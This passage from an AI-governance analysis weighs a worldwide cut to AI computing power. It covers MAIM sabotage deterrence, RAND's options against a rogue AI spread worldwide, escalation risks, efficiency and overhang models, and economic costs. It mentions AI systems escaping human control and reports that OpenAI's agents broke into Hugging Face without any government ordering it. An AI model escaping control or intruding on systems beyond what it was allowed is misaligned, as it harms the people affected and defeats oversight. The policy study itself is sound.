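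If an outsider still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then interfere with the project through cyber operations, and then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases they could destroy the hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already written in *Time* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A member that left the agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its own chip clusters, and could face the same measures afterward.

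Cutting off the supply of new chips could plausibly work against a country that has few chips and can't make more. It would work slowly, because most of the chips the country already owned would last through a two-year emergency, but those chips might not matter much.

The plan includes no good way to respond if the United States or China refuses. MIRI calls it vital that the countries with the most chips join. It expects to persuade the others largely because they depend on American and Chinese trade and technology, but neither the United States nor China depends on the coalition in that way. MIRI also recognizes that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted they could stop an outsider.

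### Threatening to sabotage a rival's projects

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy that could begin without an agreement. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let a rival dominate it.

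They argue that if only one country had AI systems that far outperformed human scientists and engineers, it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises to behave well, and would also suffer if it lost control of its AI. The rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would be less inclined to start one.

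The threatened response would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name fully automated AI research as the clearest reason to act. They cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also think sabotage is feasible today, because frontier data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

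MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on how to do it more safely. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, explain how they would escalate, and let others verify what their data centers are doing. Governments would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them, though weak security also makes a project easier for criminals to steal from. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that stability would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it.

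MAIM is narrower than a compute cut because a successful threat would stop particular projects, while companies could keep using most of the world's chips to serve customers. The threat could still support a cut by giving a reluctant government a reason to negotiate one.

### Why the threats might fail

A month after the proposal appeared, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. The table lists their objections alongside replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

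| What steadies nuclear deterrence | Objection from Wildeford and Delaney | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A launched missile crosses an obvious line | AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | Automated research is a usable line, and some ambiguity can also deter |
| Everyone can see an attack coming | A rival could hide a project, or outsiders could misjudge its abilities | Large data centers are hard to hide, and states already spy on them |
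| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who would do it |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether defenses would survive an attack by advanced AI | MAIM relies on stopping projects early and needs no retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild | Today's AI projects are highly vulnerable |
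| Warheads don't launch themselves | An AI system might escape control | This gives other states more reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments think about AI this way | Their views will change as they see what is at stake |

The replies about attribution and retaliation are fair, since MAIM is a threat to act before a rival's project succeeds. The reply about whether sabotage works is the weakest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy and an attack on hardware would probably miss much of it. Abecassis had taken part in exercises where teams playing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects. He had never seen this stop AI development, though he notes that the sample is small.

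He also finds part of the proposal circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that halts its own project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Let V be what the country expects to gain from finishing, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any further punishment that comes with the attack. Ignoring the money the project costs, the threat makes stopping the better choice only if:

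C > (1 − p)V

If sabotage succeeds half the time, the punishment has to do the country harm equal to half of V, while a tenth of V is enough if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten. But V could be the value of dominance over every rival, and even a tenth of that is a great deal. Abecassis concludes that a sufficient threat would probably have to include attacks on targets other than AI, which would be far more dangerous. Leaders who hate to lose a large investment might back down sooner than the formula implies.

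Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. Protecting its project from sabotage would use up resources and slow the project down, and other governments would learn from its refusal to negotiate what kind of government they were dealing with.

Delaney later put numbers on the prediction in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country making threats. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay US development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war:

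0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's guesses. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Even his successful case requires a delay of only six months, half the length of the shortest cut Buterin asks for.

Abecassis would move the threat to an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This suits a compute cut better than MAIM's original red line, because outsiders can detect a large data center's heat more reliably than they can judge what its AI can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to control the pace of AI.

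Attacks on nuclear programs have mostly delayed them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. Outside estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. The Pentagon estimated that US strikes in June 2025 had set Iran's program back by one to two years. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. MIRI cites both countries as precedents for dealing with states outside an agreement, and a delay of one to two years is as long as the cut Buterin wants. But the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

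### Worldwide measures that need nobody's consent

A government might also look for a way to stop AI everywhere at once. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened the US government or human survival. The study shows how little one country could achieve worldwide without the others, although it isn't about states that refuse a cut. Vermeer left out missile strikes on data centers and power supplies because he thought they would be difficult to extend to the whole world.

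| Option | What it would disable | Main harm | Vermeer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Power grids and electronics, to an unknown extent | Loss of power and communications, possible nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Internet shutdown | Communication between copies of the AI | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | Partial disruption may be possible, a complete shutdown probably isn't |
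| AI tools sent after the rogue AI | Its copies, or its access to computing power | The tools might also escape control | Relatively promising, but highly speculative |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could damage unprotected electronics, but ordinary building materials weaken it, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer says nobody could know the real effect without trying it. Covering the world would probably take hundreds of nuclear explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of an attack. The pulse would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, and it might not if the AI had shielded machines or backups.

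Delaney mentions the more alarming view that a few such explosions over the United States could set AI development back by years. Vermeer's findings cast doubt on how many chips would break, but he agrees that the pulse could disable the power grid. A country that lost its grid could lose much of its compute, and its people would lose electricity too.

Shutting down the internet would do little to a state that refused a cut, because its chips could continue training inside their own buildings. It would also require many organizations in different countries to act together, because traffic can take so many routes. Vermeer thinks the most practical approach would be to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Most of the organizations at its core are American, and the rest are in allied countries. But people need that directory more than a capable AI would,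 since an AI could store the addresses. At best, a shutdown would contain an AI, and people would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet.

One of the AI tools would work like a compute cut by copying itself onto the machines that the rogue AI was using and occupying them with useless calculations. Another would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer doubts that such a tool could be both independent enough to win and restricted enough to stay under human control, though its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power.

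Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone would be risky and probably inadequate.

### How an attack could lead to a larger war

An attack on a refusing state's data centers would probably be based on uncertain evidence. If the state ran its sites openly, satellites could show that they were operating, but not whether they were training a dangerous model. Suppose 10 of its 100 large sites are training such a model, and foreign intelligence agencies correctly identify 80% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag 8 sites that are training dangerous models and 9 that are not, so an attacker that struck every flagged site would hit more wrong targets than right ones.

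The victim may have just as much trouble identifying its attacker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any government ordering it. If an American company's agents damaged a Chinese data center in the same way, Chinese officials might well suspect deliberate sabotage. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could help prevent that mistake if each side believed the other.

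Even a correctly chosen target may do a lot of civilian computing, so an attack meant to stop one training run could disrupt hospitals and banks that rent servers in the same building. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, which could make the attack look like a much broader one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open whether AI companies and their scientists become lawful targets when armed forces use their systems.

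Many sites are also close to people or belong to foreign companies. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and the data centers of northern Virginia are on the outskirts of Washington. A strike on an American-owned data center abroad could involve both the United States and the host country. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want new sites built in remote places, away from military bases and essential services, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, but this wouldn't help with existing sites. Chip factories are even more dangerous targets because nearly all the advanced ones are in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would already make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

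The victim might retaliate with more force than the attacker expected. Wildeford and Delaney note that US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, China's threats would not be very credible, and Washington might ignore them. The danger is greatest if Washington ignores a threat that Beijing means to carry out.

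Waiting could also make an attack harder. A government that expected sabotage could move its chips underground, spread them over many sites or improve its defenses against cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that saw these defenses being built would have a reason to attack before they were finished, so the government would have a reason to build them quickly and in secret.

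In a nuclear standoff, both sides can usually afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize, V*, that would justify a first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of striking. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when the prize exceeds about 12. If the enemy can hide most of its weapons and the chance falls to 10%, the prize must exceed 910. The paper argues that a country falling behind in AI has no protection comparable to hidden weapons. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone else, and if it loses control of its AI, the others suffer too. Waiting may therefore seem almost as dangerous as attacking.

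Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these pressures come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it saw no other way to stop its rivals. This is a good argument for agreeing on warnings and inspections early, but it doesn't make an attack safer once a state has refused.

Destroying the largest computing sites of a state that refuses could add little to a worldwide cut. If China alone refused and everyone else cut by 90%, the world's compute would fall by about 80%. Epoch AI estimates that the sites on its list hold 46% of compute worldwide. If China's largest sites held the same share of its compute and other countries destroyed them all, the total cut would rise only to about 85%, and China would still have about 40% of the world's remaining compute.

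## How long a cut would hold and what follows it

Even a cut that every country joined would lose force over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If methods become e times as efficient each year and the cut leaves a share s of the world's compute, then after t years the remaining chips can do s × e^t times what the whole stock could do on the day of the cut. They regain the old level when this product reaches 1:

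t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(e)

| Yearly efficiency gain (e) | Years to regain the old level with 10% left | With 1% left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If efficiency triples each year, a 90% cut keeps AI developers below their starting point for slightly longer than the one to two years Buterin wants.

When developers regained the old level of effective compute (chips times efficiency), they would still be behind where they would have been without the cut. Two years of annual growth of 2.5-fold in chips and threefold in efficiency would have multiplied effective compute by about 56. The old level matters because it is roughly where somebody judged AI dangerous enough to make the cut. If models were already dangerous at half that level, a 90% cut at e = 3 would keep developers below the danger point for only a year and a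 half.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Most published estimates of e are between 2 and 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes that range from a 2024 study, and Scher and Thiergart use a figure of about 3. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60. If e were 60, efficiency gains would offset a 90% cut in about seven months.

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two methods. One looks for newer models that match an older model's abilities with less training compute, and the other tracks how much more capable models become with a fixed amount of training compute.

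Better methods are also hard to separate from bigger budgets, since the two grew together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. They cite an argument that correcting for the growth in budgets could shrink the total by a factor of ten, which would lower the annual gain to about 2 times.

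Their own experiments suggest even slower progress for small models. They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they credit other improvements in the literature with less than another tenfold. Combined, that is less than a hundredfold gain over 11 years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

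Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models get bigger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Developers who had to return to smaller training runs would therefore lose part of the gain. They might lose little from a tenfold reduction, though, because today's largest models are far larger than the models in these experiments, which had at most 29 million parameters.

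### Research needs chips too

The formula assumes that e stays the same during a cut, but researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with a standard equation from the economics of ideas. If A is the efficiency reached so far and E is the compute available for experiments, then:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

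In the model, more compute for experiments speeds up progress. The model also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows toward 2030. The model predicts that AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One of the model's predictions fitted fairly well with results from differently sized versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but the paper does not present this as decisive evidence.

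Whitfill and colleagues studied slower growth, not a sudden cut, but their equation allows a rough calculation. If compute for experiments falls to a share r of what it was, the yearly gain at first falls from e to:

e^(r^λ)

Suppose λ is one half, so researchers need four times the compute to work twice as fast, and that e was 3 before a 90% cut. Suppose also that developers had split their compute evenly between research and serving customers, as OpenAI did in 2025.

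| What developers do with the remaining compute | Research compute left | Yearly efficiency gain | Years to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce every use equally | 10% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Stop serving customers and do only research | 20% | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Carry on as before, under an exemption for research | 100% | 3 | 2.1 |

The length of a cut therefore depends heavily on who gets the remaining chips. A government that gave all of them to its leading AI companies, perhaps for safety research, could shorten its own cut by years. For a 99% cut with equal reductions, the same calculation gives 42 years, which is too long to take seriously. No field of computing has lost 99% of its experiments, so nobody knows how researchers would respond.

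Many useful ideas need very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the study Scher cites, examined 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more than eight H100s, and a quarter needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. The requirements are rising, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, but a 90% cut would still leave millions of them.

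Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts, most later tests on larger models and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret, so the true computing requirements may be much higher. Some ideas also work only at scale. felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that training models to reason would have achieved little with models the size of GPT-2, however much research went into it. But a shortage of chips would encourage researchers to look for methods that need fewer chips, and those methods would weaken a cut the most.

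Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems that do research could speed up progress, but these systems also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and compute for running the AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks, and a general cut would reduce both kinds of compute.

Efficiency gains would probably not slow right away, since developers would still have unused results from earlier experiments. If e is about 3 before the cut, a 90% cut without exemptions might plausibly hold for three to six years. A much higher e, or a new kind of AI that needs far less compute, would make that period much shorter.

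### An agreement may fail before the cut does

Governments might also abandon a cut because each fears another is secretly making progress. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips.

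One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after:

months to catch up = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying helps less as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. In Gan's example, copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, and catching up takes 12 months. (The formula treats a as constant, while the example also allows for growing compute.)

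If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. The leader has 12 months to do this if the cheating starts when the pause does. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts later has more chips to use. Although the visible gap between the countries stays the same, the leader has 8.6 months if the cheating starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

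Gan then gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late, and 1.0 if both race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it resumes too, and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of discovery, p, is high enough:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5, so p ≥ 32%

This is enough to make the risk of cheating outweigh the gain, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so few governments would be reassured.

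A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. If inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). To reach 32%, they need m = 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Since keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that still works is therefore:

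0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months by 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never holds |
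| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cooperation never holds |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |

The date depends most on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, but it also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, which Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government values survival compared with control over its rivals. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

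The example also uses fairly mild risks of catastrophe. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so the leader's threat to respond isn't credible. Another assumption is that falling behind for a while is a serious loss in itself. In the main example, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out a 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

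The exact month is therefore not a forecast, but the example suggests how much a halt to chip production would help. With such a halt, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up however late it started, well above the 6.9 months that cooperation requires. Better methods could still shorten that time, because a secret project could use them too.

### Turning the chips back on

When a cut ends, developers could have many more usable chips and better methods than they had the day before. The size of this backlog, called an overhang, depends on what continued during the cut. The next table shows effective compute after a two-year cut that limited the world to a tenth of its original stock, with 1 as the level on the day the cut began. Where chip production continued, the stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

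| Yearly efficiency gain during the cut | Just before the end | Just after, if chip production had stopped | Just after, if it had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 56 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 12 |

If chip production and research both continue at full speed during a cut, ending it returns the world to where it would have been anyway, in a jump of more than sixtyfold. The jump would take some months, because developers would have to install the new chips and train new models. If production stops and research slows, the world restarts at only about twice its old level. Avoiding the larger jump is therefore a second reason to stop chip production, besides keeping an agreement stable.

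felipecalerof argues that an overhang can make a pause useless or worse. What matters in this view is how long people have to prepare during the "critical window", when AI is close to being dangerous and researchers can learn the most about making it safe. A six-month pause long before the window opens only moves it six months later. If development then speeds up to catch up, AI may pass through the window faster than it would have without the pause.

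A staged return would reduce this danger. Governments could raise the permitted share of compute step by step, and stop if tests of the newest models gave bad results. Suppose they had stopped chip production and wanted usable compute to grow at its earlier rate of 2.5-fold a year. They would then need:

ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.5 years

A two-year cut would thus mean four and a half years of restrictions. Governments could finish in one year by raising usable compute 21% a month, but that is nearly three times the normal rate.

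Inspectors would have to stay until the end, and owners with idle chips would press for a faster schedule. felipecalerof adds that a bigger overhang makes cheating easier and more rewarding, because reaching the limit costs less and breaking it yields more. Buterin's hardware lock would need changes to allow a staged return, since all locked chips restart as soon as the weekly signatures resume.

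There is little historical evidence that technologies advance unusually fast after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an external event halted progress and the technology then caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while aircraft engineers developed the jet engine. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

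Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but the delay came from a technical problem that required three changes at once. After the United States lifted Prohibition in 1933, Americans drank less alcohol than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that a burst of improvement had made drinks much cheaper, though the researcher couldn't find good figures for production costs. A commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested the US navy between the world wars as another example, but the pattern didn't appear in the other great powers' navies.

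AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such leaps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them in 1975 under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return. When a technology is the main customer for its most important input, a pause also reduces demand for that input and slows its progress. This applies to AI and its chips, but not to fast cars, which were never an important market for jet engines.

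A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may be different because it depends heavily on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is even stronger for a compute cut, because none of the historical cases involved millions of finished machines that could simply be switched on. The history is good evidence that investment and research might recover slowly, but weak evidence that computing power would. China's Bitcoin ban is a closer comparison, and worldwide computing power recovered within months of it.

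### When to use the brake

*The Closing Window* examines what could take away governments' ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Its author, Peter Barnett of MIRI, also made the study of 36 innovations. He starts with the kind of agreement that MIRI proposes, works out what it depends on, and identifies 15 developments that would undermine it. He marks which ones could cause or worsen the others and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The ratings are his own, and he doesn't estimate how likely each development is.

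| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a US–China war |
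| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; lack of deterrence |

Everything in the first row is information, or software that can copy itself. The creation of a dangerous model is the central event in his analysis because eight of the other 14 developments could directly lead to it. A developer might delete every copy of such a model and still be unable to prove it to other governments.

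*The Closing Window* concludes that governments should prepare early, because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Growth in compute and efficiency leads to the same conclusion. If the world's chips grow 2.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. A 90% cut would then leave as much effective compute as the whole world had this long before the cut:

ln(10) ÷ ln(7.5) ≈ 1.1 years

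A government that waits 14 months would have to cut computing power by 90% to return to the effective level it could have frozen at the start without switching anything off.

The case for delaying a cut is that it can last only for a limited time, and that time is more useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Safety researchers can then study models that resemble the dangerous ones and use better AI to help them. An early pause also stops people from learning at what point AI becomes dangerous. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

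But a three-month window leaves little room for error. If governments have no hardware lock, register or inspectors when it starts, they may spend the whole period arranging the cut. Waiting close to the danger also gives thieves more time to steal a very capable model.

felipecalerof would avoid choosing a single moment. Governments would cap the compute that each company can use for research, tax heavy use below the cap, and limit the size of individual training runs. They could tighten or loosen these limits as they learned more, and allow more research to companies that showed they could manage the risks. This would give more time near the danger than an early pause, and a smaller overhang. Like a training cap, it would do little about a dangerous system that is already running.

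The disagreement is mostly about warning signs. felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if harm comes very suddenly, if preparation takes too long for a slowdown to be enough, or if no reliable signs show where the danger begins. Barnett believes that reliable signs don't exist yet, and if he is right, waiting for the best moment is risky.

Both agree that governments must build the means of restraint in advance. Most of the steps in *The Closing Window*, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing ways to monitor them, would let AI development continue for now. They would cost much less than a cut, and governments could take them without first agreeing on when to make one. The main political objection is that a government with the power to cut computing might use it too readily. Starting with weak limits could make stronger ones easier to accept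 later, but would also give officials that power before anyone had shown they needed it.

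## What a cut would cost

A 90% worldwide cut lasting one year would cost roughly $0.4–1.4 trillion, or 0.3–1.2% of the world's yearly output of about $120 trillion. This total adds up rough estimates, several of which rest on untested assumptions. It leaves out the cost of a financial crisis and of any fighting with states that refuse.

### Idle hardware and lost sales

Suppose the world's AI hardware cost $1 trillion and lasts five years. Its owners use up $200 billion of it each year, so leaving 90% of it idle for a year wastes:

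0.9 × $1 trillion ÷ 5 = $180 billion

The companies' spending gives a better figure than the round trillion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026, and its figures imply about $250 billion for 2024. If spending grew at a steady rate, the total for 2024–2026 is about $1.4 trillion. Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius plan to invest another $243 billion, most of it in 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Some of this money pays for buildings, power equipment and warehouses. If half to three quarters of the combined $1.6 trillion bought AI hardware, the hardware cost $0.8–1.2 trillion.

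The middle of that range gives a loss of about $185 billion. With a life of three to six years, as Epoch AI estimates, the loss could be from $125 billion to $370 billion. Idle chips hardly wear out and lose value mainly because better ones come onto the market, so the loss would be smaller if chip production stopped too.

Sales of AI services are harder to isolate. Amazon's cloud business had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's Azure had $33.2 billion, but much of this was ordinary cloud computing. If AI accounted for all of their growth over the past year, which was 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Azure, their combined AI sales would be about $95 billion a year. Google, Oracle and the AI developers also sell AI services, though the developers' sales overlap with those of the cloud companies they rent from. Worldwide AI sales might therefore be $100–250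 billion a year, and losing 90% of them would cost $90–225 billion a year. Lower electricity bills would offset perhaps $20 billion of this.

Customers' payments already cover the chips that serve them, so adding the full hardware loss to the full sales loss would count many chips twice. The estimate below therefore includes idle hardware only if it would otherwise be used for research and training, which bring in no sales yet. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped American developers used up to about a quarter of the world's compute for research and training, so the estimate includes a quarter of the hardware loss, or $30–90 billion.

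### Canceled investment, debt and share prices

Investment is even easier to count twice. A company buys chips for the sales they will bring, so the price of a canceled order and the lost sales largely measure the same thing. The company also keeps the money it would have spent. The loss to the economy is the work that builders and chip factories would have done and can't replace with other work within the year.

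The eight companies plan to invest a total of about $970 billion. Bank of America expects spending by the largest cloud companies to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If a cut stopped $1 trillion of investment and left 20–50% of the workers and factories involved without other work, the loss would be $200–500 billion. The loss would be smaller if companies trusted governments to end the cut on time and kept building.

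A cut would hurt the United States more than any other country. The four largest spenders invested $210 billion in the third quarter, $96 billion more than a year earlier. That increase equals about 1.3% of US output for the quarter, though imported chips and data centers abroad make the effect on US growth smaller. Wilkins reported that AI investment provided about half of US growth in 2025. A sudden stop would remove the whole $210 billion, which is 2.8% of quarterly output before subtracting imports and spending abroad.

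Many of the companies are also borrowing to build. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. These three could probably survive a year of lower sales, but smaller companies that only rent out AI chips might not be able to pay their lenders.

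Share prices would fall as soon as investors expected a cut. After the October results, worries about AI spending took nearly $900 billion off the market value of the big technology companies. Alphabet alone lost about $500 billion in a day, roughly an eighth of its value. These losses shouldn't be added to the total cost, because a share price is an estimate of future profits and the total already includes lost sales. But households spend less when their shares lose value. If AI-related shares fell by $10 trillion and households cut spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion.

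In the worst case, unpaid loans would cause banks to fail. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States and many other economies nearly 4% of their output. A worldwide recession of that size would cost $4.8 trillion, several times as much as everything else in the estimate. Governments could lower this risk by promising in advance to support lenders or to pay part of the interest on idle data centers.

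Some of the investment might disappear without a cut. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 52% of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one of the biggest cloud companies to announce lower capital spending within six months. If investors abandoned AI shortly before an emergency, the cut itself would cost less.

### Customers and other uses of the chips

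A service is usually worth more to customers than they pay for it, and firms that have built their work around AI would also have to reorganize. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt such work "overnight". Smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Demand isn't weakening. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies in the summer of 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

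Nobody has measured how much customers would lose. If the harm beyond the lost service came to between half and twice the price of that service, it would total $45–450 billion. This is the widest range in the estimate, and a cut without warning would cause harm near the upper end.

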